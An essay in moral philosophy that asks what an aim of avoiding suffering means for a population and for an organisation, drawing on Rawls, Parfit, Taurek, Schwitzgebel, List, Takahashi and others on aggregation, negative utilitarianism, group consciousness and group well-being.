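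Put this way, the argument avoids both objections, because Mill no longer claims that the sum is good for anybody in particular. But utilitarians also believe that a larger sum is always better than a smaller one, however it is distributed, and that everyone has reason to promote it, and the argument proves neither claim. By van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rule, a property passes from parts to a whole only if it does not depend on how the parts fit together, and utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether goodness depends on this. Almost everyone would accept that two toothaches are bad if each of them is, but they may still deny that it is right to give one person a toothache to spare another a worse one.

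### Repayment

Some patients with blood cancer have their own bone marrow drawn before treatment and returned afterwards, while others need a donor. Suppose that drawing the marrow causes 10 units of suffering and later spares the patient 40. Leila can use her own marrow, so her suffering falls by 30 overall. Tomas needs marrow from Vera. If she donates, total suffering also falls by 30, but Vera bears the 10 and only Tomas benefits.

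In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls explains why people overlook this difference. Each of us may accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and it seems natural that a society should balance losses and gains between its members in the same way. Utilitarians often picture an impartial spectator who imagines everyone's desires as his own and satisfies as many of them as he can. Rawls objects that this fuses many people into one, and concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If the right principle for a thing depends on its nature, and societies consist of separate people with separate ends, we have no reason to expect the principle for one person to suit a society.

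Rawls allowed that people might have other reasons to adopt a principle of utility. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, add that many arguments for utilitarianism never treat society as one individual. Harsanyi's theorem is one example, though it assumes that a group should choose as consistently as a single rational person.

A broader form of the objection applies to the conclusion, whatever reasoning led to it. Robert Nozick wrote that a person used for someone else's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Chappell and Meissner reply that Tomas, too, is a separate person with only one life. If Vera's lack of repayment were enough to make the conclusion wrong, it would also be wrong to tax the rich to help people in need, yet most critics of utilitarianism accept such taxes.

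They also mention that people might agree to such trade-offs in advance. If Tomas and Vera each had an even chance of being the patient or the donor, a rule requiring donation would reduce each person's expected suffering from 20 to 5. This is a good reason to adopt the rule if both face equal risks. It is weaker if Vera was never at risk of the disease, because the equal chances are then imaginary, like those in Harsanyi's "great lottery of life".

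The contrast between a population and a person also depends on the unity of a single life, which Parfit (1973) questions in *Later selves and moral principles*. On what he calls the Simple View, being the same person over time is a deep fact beyond any continuity of body and mind. On the Complex View, which he prefers, it consists only in those continuities, and some of the connections weaken over the years. He imagines a child who must undergo a hardship that will bring a greater benefit either to the child as an adult or to someone else. Most people think it matters who benefits, but it may matter less than they think if the adult will have little in common with the child.

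One could draw the opposite conclusion and demand fairness within lives too, so that it would be unfair to burden the child even for the adult's sake. Parfit accepts that the Complex View may extend principles of fairness in this way, but he thinks it also gives them less weight, and that this effect is probably stronger. He agrees with Rawls that nothing Tomas gains can compensate Vera, since compensation has to go to the person who bore the burden. But he thinks her burden can still be outweighed. Saying that Tomas's 40 outweighs Vera's 10 means that we should relieve the 40 even if Vera then suffers the 10, which doesn't require them to be the same person.

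The distinction between compensating and outweighing is useful whatever one thinks about identity, but the argument from identity is less secure. It is most persuasive over decades, but Leila gets her marrow back within weeks, when almost all her psychological connections are intact, whereas no such connections link Vera with Tomas. Parfit holds that identity matters less even in cases like Leila's, because it consists only of these connections. Someone who accepts the Complex View could instead conclude that the connections are what matter, and that they still distinguish Leila's case from Vera's.

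### Does anyone suffer the sum?

*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) quotes in full a passage in which the writer C. S. Lewis imagined two people sitting side by side, each with a toothache of intensity x. Lewis accepted that one may say the room contains 2x of pain, but pointed out that nobody in it is suffering 2x. He concluded that there is "no such thing as a sum of suffering" and that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Taurek (1977) argued similarly in *Should the numbers count?* that many people's minor headaches do not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

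No one feels the sum of many people's pains, but Parfit points out that people who add suffering don't think anyone does. They claim that many small pains can together be as bad as a large one. We already accept this within one life. A person might reasonably prefer one migraine to fifty headaches on different days, although she would never feel all fifty at once. Parfit asks why someone who requires a sum of pain to be felt by one person shouldn't also require it to be felt at one time. Under that second requirement, no pain, however intense, would be very bad if it were short enough.

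Taurek can't rely on Arrow's doubts about comparing different people's utilities, since he writes of one person's pain being fifty times more intense than other people's. Parfit therefore suggests that Taurek may be making the moral claim that it is no worse for a million people to suffer than for one person to suffer as much as each of them.

Taurek's main argument for this concerns a rescuer who can save either one stranger, David, or five others. Taurek argues that David would do nothing wrong by preferring his own rescue, so the five deaths can't be the worse outcome. Parfit replies that a person may prefer the worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him. David's permission to put himself first also doesn't extend to a rescuer who loses nothing either way. Taurek would toss a coin to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers that saving the five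 also gives each person equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Parfit's reply is convincing on the factual question. Two toothaches are more suffering than one, even though nobody has both. But someone who adds up suffering can still make the mistake of caring about the total instead of the people. Chappell and Meissner describe Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They think a utilitarian should be torn instead, because each person's welfare is a separate good, and saving one person doesn't cancel the loss of the other. On this account, a population's aim of avoiding suffering is a collection of aims, one for each person, and the sum is a way to choose between them when they conflict.

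### Total, average and worst-off

Once the aim covers several people, "less suffering" can mean different things. The table applies three measures to some small populations.

| Who exists, and how much they suffer | Total | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Five at 10 and one at 1 | 51 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Five at 10 and one at 0 | 50 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Five at 0 and one at 40 | 40 | 6.7 | 40 |
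| Nobody | 0 | – | – |

If a sixth person who suffers 1 unit joins the original five, total suffering rises, average suffering falls, and the worst-off suffer as much as before. Her arrival therefore makes things worse, better or neither, depending on the measure, even though nothing has changed for the other five. The question of how to count an addition doesn't arise for one person whose lifespan is fixed.

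The third and fourth rows show a choice that arises even when nobody is added. Suppose that a relief organisation can help either one person who suffers 40 or five who suffer 10 each. If it wants the smallest total, it helps the five, leaving 40 units instead of 50. If it wants the worst-off person to suffer as little as possible, it helps the one, and nobody is left above 10. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) sharpens the conflict by making the totals equal. It compares sparing five people a pain of x each with sparing one person a pain of 5x, so each of the five has only a fifth as much at stake as the one.

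Each measure has consequences that are hard to accept. By the average, adding a hundred people who suffer 9 to a world whose only inhabitant suffers 10 would be an improvement, since the average would fall to about 9.01. By the worst-off measure, adding a million people at 10 to the original five would make no difference. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, this measure would favor giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that left that person unharmed. By the total, leaving one person at 40 to spare 4,001 people 0.01 each would be right.

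The worst-off measure also depends on the period it covers. In an example from Parfit, with numbers added here, many people suffered 40 units of pain yesterday and face 10 today, while one man suffered 10 yesterday and faces 40 today. He is the worst-off if we count only today. Over both days, anyone who gets no help will have suffered 50, so the measure gives no reason to favor him. Parfit thinks past pains count when we ask who has the stronger claim to relief.

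Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off, which is a compromise between the total and the worst-off measures. If we square each person's suffering before adding, sixteen people at 10 equal one person at 40, whereas with simple addition four would be enough. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, rescuing Jones from an hour of severe pain in a television transmitter room would interrupt a football match that very many people are enjoying. Almost everyone would rescue Jones. Scanlon took the case to count against adding up small benefits, while Parfit thought it might only show that Jones has priority because he is so much worse off.

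An aim that covers only suffering gives the same verdict more simply, since the viewers' pleasure doesn't count. The difficulty returns if missing the match causes each viewer a little distress. If each person's distress is squared before adding, it would take more than 16 million people at 0.01 to outweigh one at 40, but a large enough audience still could. Chappell and Meissner suspect that we resist this because we can't grasp such numbers. *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) argues that giving priority to the worse-off fails to respect the distinction between persons in much the same ways as utilitarianism does.

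Parfit also argued against refusing to add up small benefits. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. If we made this choice once for each person in a community of just over a million, everyone would gain a year. If we gave everyone else a minute each time instead, everyone would gain about two years. Chappell and Meissner extend this to a single choice, arguing that the value of one choice does not depend on the others. A critic can answer that repetition matters because the person who loses a year in one round gets it back, minute by minute, in the others. In a single round she gets nothing back, which was Nozick's complaint.

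### An empty world

If the number of people can change, removing a suffering person lowers total suffering just as curing that person does, and a world with no people has no suffering.

Karl Popper argued in 1945 that public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than to increase happiness. In a 1958 article, the philosopher R. N. Smart called the view that we should minimise suffering "negative utilitarianism" and raised what is still the standard objection to it. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Anyone who goes on living will suffer, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use the weapon.

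Knutsson and Vinding, who defend giving priority to reducing suffering, complain that critics rarely specify which view they are attacking. They take the target to be the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative well-being. Many views that prioritize reducing suffering differ from this one. Some also count happiness but give it less weight, and others include duties and rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. In 1979 Ragnar Ohlsson proposed that nobody may benefit people with acceptable lives if this results in someone else's death or unbearable suffering, however large the gain.

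Such a norm is a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to pursue a goal. According to *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* (2020), Nozick's case for side constraints, like Rawls's objection, appeals to facts about persons. Another way to block the conclusion is to count death as a harm. If each death counts as 100 units of harm, killing the five people who suffer 10 units each does 500 units of harm to prevent 50.

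These answers explain why the ruler may not use the weapon, but not why an empty world would be a loss. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would die out without any killing or violation of rights. Thomas Hurka calls it absurd to prefer nothing at all to a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. This preference does not trouble Knutsson and Vinding, who find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake and regard empty space as flawless and lacking nothing. Readers who think that happy lives are worth creating will need a second aim besides avoiding suffering.

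Other defenders point to practical consequences. Ajantaival (2021), in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, assumes for the sake of argument that only suffering matters in itself, and still finds strong reasons for co-operation and nonviolence. People suffer when others override their choices, and those who use force risk a backlash. Conflict between people with different values could also make the long-term future more ruthless, with much more suffering. Even rest and enjoyment can help reduce suffering, since people who burn out can do little for others.

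This is sound advice for anyone who wants to reduce suffering, because no one has a weapon like the ruler's and trying to build one would probably cause terrible suffering. But it doesn't answer Smart's case, in which the weapon is certain to work. In that case, someone with a pure minimising view must either accept the conclusion or change the view.

Knutsson and Vinding also argue that classical utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering, is at least as vulnerable to Smart's objection. Suppose the present population's happiness will exceed its suffering by 100, and a successor population's would exceed it by 1,000. If killing everyone to make room caused 500 units of suffering, the net total would still be 500, which is more than 100, so a classical utilitarian would have to approve. Smart's objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer the classical view, and the trouble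 seems to come largely from maximising a sum without constraints. However, the classical utilitarian needs a better population to replace the old one, whereas the negative utilitarian would prefer an empty world to one with a single future toothache, if emptying it were painless.

### Causing and minimising

Not causing suffering is a different aim from minimising it. Suppose a prison guard can stop his colleagues from beating five prisoners only by beating one himself, and each beating causes 40 units of suffering. He should beat the one if his goal is to minimise suffering, because 40 is less than 200, but he should refuse if he has a duty not to cause it. That duty doesn't depend on how many beatings the others carry out, so he doesn't need to add up the suffering to know what it requires.

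The duty not to cause suffering needs exceptions, or it would forbid a doctor to draw Leila's marrow. She is repaid and consents. Vera isn't repaid, but she can also consent, and if she volunteers, little remains of the complaint that others are using her. Smart's weapon is painless, so the duty wouldn't forbid its use. Forbidding it requires a separate duty not to kill, which may be why Ohlsson's norm mentions death as well as suffering.

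The goal also covers suffering that nobody causes, such as that from an earthquake. If everyone kept the duty perfectly, no guard would beat a prisoner, but people with leukaemia would suffer as much as before. Vera could leave Tomas without marrow and still keep the duty.

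## Can a group itself suffer or fare badly?

Vera, Tomas and the prisoners can all feel pain, so it is clear what avoiding their suffering would involve. It is much less clear on the corporate reading, where the organisation itself must not suffer. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a group can feel anything, whether things can go badly for it even if it feels nothing, and whether anyone owes it anything for its own sake. The answers can differ. For example, people keep promises to a university without supposing that it would feel hurt if they broke them.

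Some of the confusion comes from the word "conscious." *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) distinguishes awareness, which means having information available for use, from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Groups can be aware of things, as the FBI may be aware of a fact in an investigation. List also finds a counterpart to sleep in his own university, which closes its offices during the vacation and responds only to emergencies, such as a scandal in the press. But suffering requires felt experience. A charity that notices a fall in donations and cuts its spending is aware of trouble, but this doesn't show that it suffers.

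Most people doubt that groups feel. Participants in a 2007 study by Knobe and Prinz were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, although a later study by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggests that this intuition varies somewhat between cultures. Huebner also points out that we are conscious, even though it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bone could be.

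### A nation as a brain

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the citizens of China each doing the job of one neuron, linked by telecommunications. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, so if the citizens reproduced the organisation of a brain in pain, the nation would be in pain too. Block doubted that the nation would feel anything, and counted this against functionalism.

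Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, accepts the kind of conclusion that Block found incredible. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. They usually think that rabbits are conscious too, and that intelligent aliens would be, even with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel describes two such aliens. A supersquid's brain is spread over a thousand limbs, which can detach and roam the sea while staying in contact by light signals. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and talk like people, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads admire Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who he was.

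If supersquids are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts. If antheads are conscious, those parts can be animals, and if rabbits are conscious, the being need not be very intelligent. The United States is made up of people with gaps between them. In an earlier draft, Schwitzgebel (2012) adds that it exchanges vast amounts of information internally, responds to its surroundings in goal-directed ways, and reports on its own condition. Schwitzgebel admits that it is bizarre to conclude that the United States is conscious, but much of physics is also bizarre.

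The step from antheads to the United States is the weakest. When an anthead remarks how airy it felt to be without a body, no insect composed the sentence, so we have some reason to credit the remark to the anthead. When the United States issues a statement, officials wrote it, and their minds seem enough to explain it. David Chalmers has similarly suggested that the country may lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from the people in it and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that, on some leading theories, a human mind's abilities also come mostly from specialised subsystems. But those subsystems do not write our sentences with us in mind, as officials write a country's statements with the country in mind.

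### Minds inside minds

A simple way to rule out conscious nations is to say that no conscious being can have conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam adopted a rule of this kind for pain in 1965, and his only argument was that it kept a swarm of bees from counting as a single animal that feels pain. Block objected with a case in which tiny conscious creatures move into your brain and each takes over the work of one neuron. You would go on talking and behaving as before, but by Putnam's rule you would no longer feel pain.

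The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi instead holds that when one system is part of another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a big enough election, with enough measures on the ballot, might integrate more information than a voter's brain. If so, at some point a single extra postal vote would make every voter lose consciousness, without anyone noticing a difference.

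Kammerer (2015) tries to repair the rule in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. Under the revised rule, a whole lacks a conscious state if the organisation that would otherwise produce that state works only because some of the parts have conscious thoughts about the whole. The insects in an anthead never think about the anthead, so antheads can be conscious. The creatures in your brain might think about you, but ordinary neurons could do their job, so you are still conscious. The United States could not function if nobody in it had ever heard of it, so it isn't conscious. Presumably a relief organisation isn't conscious either, because its staff have to know whom they work for.

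The repaired rule still allows group minds. Kammerer grants that people might already be part of one without knowing it, and that some of them could even find out without ending it. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the rule may not exclude all real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it is ad hoc. The rule does seem ad hoc. Officials' thoughts about their country plausibly explain what the country does, which is a reason to think we have no evidence of a further mind, but it doesn't show that thinking about a whole prevents the whole from feeling.

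### Measuring integration

List takes a different route, through Tononi's integrated information theory, on which a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. The theory calls this quantity Φ (phi). List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't accept the theory himself. It works like this:

1. Split the system's components into two sets, A and B.
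2. Hold the present state of A fixed, set B at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state becomes on average.
3. Do the same the other way round, and add the two results.
4. Find the split for which this sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller set. The sum for that split is Φ.

Suppose ten switches stand in a ring, and at each step every switch copies the one to its left. The best split cuts the ring into two runs of five. Each run copies the state of one switch in the other run, which is one bit of uncertainty, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch flipped its own state instead of copying its neighbor, Φ would be 0. A ring of a thousand copying switches also has a Φ of only 2 bits, so a very large system can be barely integrated.

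Some evidence suggests that integration matters for consciousness in brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but as far as anyone knows it produces no consciousness, and its circuits appear to be much less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into a conscious person's cortex, it sets off a widespread, complicated response. As consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

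List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in firms, courts and states. Their departments mostly deal with their own affairs, so separating them would cut few connections. Even a board of directors would keep working fairly well if a random process replaced some of its members. Most of a group's information processing happens inside its members' heads. List concludes that a group's Φ would fall far below that of a rat or a mouse. Tononi's rule about nested systems would exclude group consciousness altogether, since each member's brain is more integrated than the group, but List does not rely on that rule.

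List needs to assume only that consciousness is impossible without a high Φ, not that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. Aaronson has described a mathematically possible system that only crunches numbers but has a very high Φ, which seems a good reason to deny that a high Φ is enough.

Some groups are more tightly knit than a corporation. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, mentions a platoon in battle, whose soldiers constantly tell one another where the enemy is, and a doubles pair in tennis. If one player began to move at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples also divide up what they remember, so each relies on the other for half of it. Kramer suggests that a group might be conscious only while working on such a task, so a company would be unconscious when its employees went home. A platoon might see and hear but have no sense of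 touch.

These examples show that members can depend heavily on one another for a task. But Φ, as List defines it, covers everything that happens in a physical system, whether or not it bears on a task. Two tennis players affect each other through what they see and hear, but this is very little information compared with what is exchanged inside either brain, so the best split would run between the players. I therefore think List has the stronger argument if the theory is right, but that is far from certain, and nobody has calculated Φ for a brain or a firm.

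Kramer also has to explain how several people's experiences could combine into a single experience. Sam Coleman argues that they can't, because if one person sees only red and another only blue, a subject who saw both together would have neither person's point of view. Luke Roelofs replies that red may be part of both a small experience and a larger one, and may seem to exclude everything else only when the smaller one occurs on its own.

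Even a conscious group might not suffer, since it might have no unpleasant experiences. Pain in animals presumably evolved because it protects their bodies, and neither Schwitzgebel's argument nor Kramer's gives a reason to think that a group would feel pain in a recession.

### Feeling through a member

On another view, a group can feel through its members, even without a mind of its own. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, imagines a university that drops in the international rankings. One of its lecturers doesn't care about rankings in her private life, but as a member of staff she feels humiliated because of the university's concern about them. Collins holds that the university is itself humiliated if she feels this within her role, because of it, while performing it, and from the university's point of view.

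Few of the members' feelings count as feelings of the group. A lecturer who gets hungry at work doesn't make the university hungry, because no role at the university requires hunger. Collins thinks that even a hunger strike probably wouldn't make the protest group hungry, since hunger, unlike humiliation, doesn't involve a judgment that the group could make.

Collins agrees that only one feeling occurs here, in one place. For anyone who wants to reduce suffering, this matters more than whose feeling it is. If the lecturer's humiliation amounts to 3 units, total suffering is 3, not 6, and it falls to 0 once she feels better. Collins's account may change who has a right to complain, but it adds no suffering beyond what the members feel.

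### Faring badly without feeling

If groups have no feelings of their own, many philosophers think nothing can be bad for them. These philosophers accept what Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, calls the consciousness requirement, which is that something has well-being only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, use it to deny that organisations have well-being. They point out that the requirement follows from hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. It also follows if friendship, knowledge and projects make a life better only when the person endorses them, and endorsement is a feeling.

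Other philosophers agree. Wayne Sumner holds that only individuals have welfare, and Andrew Lee holds that corporations have none. Josh Mund argues that things without consciousness can't have any of the plausible sources of well-being, such as satisfying desires that one consciously holds.

Takahashi grants that groups are not conscious but argues that they can still fare well or badly. Most philosophers who study well-being reject the view that only experience affects how well a life goes. A popular alternative is that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out. Firms and charities have aims and projects, and on a functionalist account these are desires, or close enough. If satisfied desires make a person better off, they should do the same for a firm.

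Objective-list theories give a similar result. On these theories, certain things are good for anyone who has them, usually including achievement, knowledge and virtue. A group can surely achieve things, and perhaps it can know things and act virtuously. Even some hedonists would have to accept that groups can have well-being, because they regard pleasure as an attitude of being pleased about something rather than as a sensation. Takahashi therefore thinks that trying to derive the consciousness requirement from theories of well-being backfires, since most of them imply that groups have well-being.

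Suppose a company raises its salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders are all better off, but the company is losing assets, which people would naturally call bad for it. Its well-being, if it has any, then can't be just the total of its members' well-being. The shareholders complicate this example because they already own the assets that fund their dividends. A workers' co-operative avoids this problem. If its ten members are about to retire and divide its $1 million reserve equally, each becomes $100,000 richer and the co-operative goes bankrupt.

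Lovett and Riedener allow that a bank has interests in the sense that a plant has an interest in good light, but they deny that this sense matters morally. They can therefore accept everything people ordinarily say about the bank's interests. Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether those interests matter morally, because people also say that cheap oil is bad for an engine.

### Daisy and Ian

Takahashi thinks that groups may have a level of well-being even if only felt pleasure and pain affect it. In Takahashi's example, Daisy lost all capacity for pleasure, pain and desire in a car accident, but she is awake and can hold a conversation. She is worse off than she used to be, and this comparison makes sense only if she still has some level of well-being, which must be zero. Something can therefore have well-being without the capacity for a positive or negative level of it, and perhaps groups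 are always at zero too.

Daisy is a doubtful model for a firm, since she is conscious and once had a good life to lose. If a group's well-being is always zero, it also can't fare badly, so it has nothing to avoid. Takahashi answers that we might still owe such a group honesty or have to keep a promise to it.

A second story is a direct challenge to the consciousness requirement. Ian suffers brain damage at age five and loses the capacity for consciousness for thirty years. He recovers, has five good years, and loses it for another thirty. He then recovers again and dies five years later, having had the capacity for only 15 of his 75 years. His life was clearly unfortunate for him, so he had some level of well-being over his life as a whole. But Takahashi argues that it is false, or at best unclear, that he had the capacity for consciousness over that whole period.

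Takahashi therefore suggests a weaker requirement, that something has well-being only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness or has a part that has well-being. Ian meets this requirement because his first five years, which went well, count as a part of him in time. A firm meets it because it has people as parts in space. The requirement still correctly excludes apples and chairs. It is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't prove that a firm or an ecosystem has well-being. Takahashi also admits that the requirement may be too permissive. If any two things make up a third, you and your desk together are an object that meets it, because you are a part that has well-being.

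The obvious response to Ian's case is that he had the capacity at some times, which is enough for his life as a whole to go well or badly, whereas a firm never has it. Takahashi replies that well-being at a time and well-being over a lifetime are so alike that the same requirement should apply to both. If a person needs the capacity at noon to have well-being at noon, they should need it throughout their life to have lifetime well-being. This seems too strict, since a life can go badly because of what happens in parts of it, much as a journey can be painful even if the traveller slept for most of it.

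The two halves of Takahashi's case are also in tension. If a firm gradually replaced all its people with unfeeling machines that kept its aims and procedures, it would have the same desires and satisfy them as often as before. Yet under the weaker requirement, it would lose its well-being when the last person left. If functional desires were enough for well-being, the people's departure shouldn't matter. Takahashi notes that the argument for group well-being doesn't need the weaker requirement. But without some such requirement, it is hard to see why a chess program with a functional desire to win doesn't fare badly every time it loses.

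### "Avoid suffering" under each theory

The table applies the instruction "avoid suffering" to an organisation that has no feelings of its own, except where it says otherwise.

| Theory of well-being | What the instruction would mean for the group | Does it apply? | Can it conflict with the members' welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pleasure and pain | The group itself feels no pain | Only if the group is conscious | Yes, if it applies |
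| Pleasure as an attitude | The group is not displeased with how things are going | Yes, if groups have such attitudes | Yes: a firm may be displeased by a pay rise that its staff enjoy |
| Satisfied desires | The group's aims are not frustrated | Yes, if functional aims count as desires | Yes: the co-operative fails while its members gain |
| Objective list | The group avoids failure, and perhaps ignorance and vice | In part, since few lists consist only of things a group can have | Yes: a firm may achieve a great deal by exhausting its staff |
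| Goods that count only when one feels good about them | The group does not lack goods that it endorses | Only if the group is conscious | Yes, if it applies |
| The sum of the members' well-being | The members suffer as little as possible in total | Yes | Not with the total, but it can with one member's welfare |

Only felt pain is suffering in the ordinary sense. Under the theories of well-being that most easily include groups, "avoid suffering" becomes "avoid frustration" or "avoid failure". The same substitution would be a mistake for a person. If a novelist wanted her books to keep selling after her death and they don't, her desire is frustrated, and some philosophers think her life went worse for it, but nobody thinks she is suffering.

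The last row is really the total reading under another name. It gives the organisation nothing to avoid beyond what its members already suffer.

### What people owe to groups

People seem to owe some things to organisations but not others, and the pattern is odd. Lovett and Riedener give examples of both. Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and a court may break up Standard Oil although it may not kill John D. Rockefeller. But someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate program and goes on holiday instead seems to wrong the university. A lawyer who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe the orphanage help when it runs out of money.

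The lawyer's duty to help does not seem to be owed to the people who brought her up, since they may all have left, and buying them flowers would not fulfil it. If organisations have claims because they are agents, that explains the promise, but it would also give Goldman Sachs a claim to the vote.

Lovett and Riedener propose that people have an interest in taking part in successful group action, as when friends run a good restaurant together. On this view, breaking a promise to Oxford harms the people who willingly take part in the university, because it makes it harder for the university to act successfully. The claim against the promise-breaker therefore belongs to those people and not to the university. Since their interest is in the university's success, the right way to make amends is to help the university rather than give its members private benefits. Rockefeller had the same kind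 of interest in Standard Oil, but the interests of consumers and competitors outweighed it.

This explains a lot with few assumptions. It works less well for an orphanage whose staff work there only for the wages, because Lovett and Riedener hold that taking part in a group benefits only those who do so willingly. The lawyer seems to owe that orphanage just as much. Perhaps the claim belongs to the children who live there now, but that wouldn't explain why she should help this orphanage rather than a poorer one across the street.

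Normative individualism is the view that only individuals matter in themselves. List endorses a version on which groups have only derivative rights, justified by what they do for individual people and perhaps animals. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not restrict corporations' spending on political campaigns. On List's view, corporations are entitled to that freedom only if it serves individuals. Critics had asked how he could treat groups as full agents and still give them weaker rights, and he answers that groups aren't conscious. He still holds a corporation fully responsible for its oil spills, because he thinks responsibility doesn't depend on consciousness.

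Officials can accept normative individualism and still ask how a group is doing. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, defines normative individualism as the claim that human beings are what ultimately matters and that each matters equally. Lyon is writing about social groups, such as women or the people of northern Uganda, which have no board or charter. A law that changes the position of women will affect many who are not yet born and can't be listed now. Counting only its effects on known individuals would miss them, so a government has good reason to ask what the law does for women as a group. The effect on the group still matters because of what happens to each woman.

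Collins goes further and argues that organisations have a few rights that aren't based entirely on the interests of individuals. If the university's humiliation is its own, it may have a right not to be shamed gratuitously. She doubts that organisations also have rights to vote or to free speech, which depend on human dignity, and thinks individuals' rights may always come first. Takahashi is inclined to give groups partial moral status, and suggests that if states have well-being, this could help explain why they may put their own citizens first.

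If a group's well-being consists in satisfied aims and matters for its own sake, then, strangely, anyone could improve the world by paying to register and maintain a thousand companies whose only aim is to go on existing. The aims of real organisations also depend partly on how their charters are worded. Suppose two relief charities could help more people by merging, but one of them would cease to exist. The merger would achieve that charity's aim if its charter mentioned only the relief of suffering, but would frustrate one of its aims if the founders had added a clause about preserving the charity. The added clause would not be a reason to reject the merger and help fewer people.
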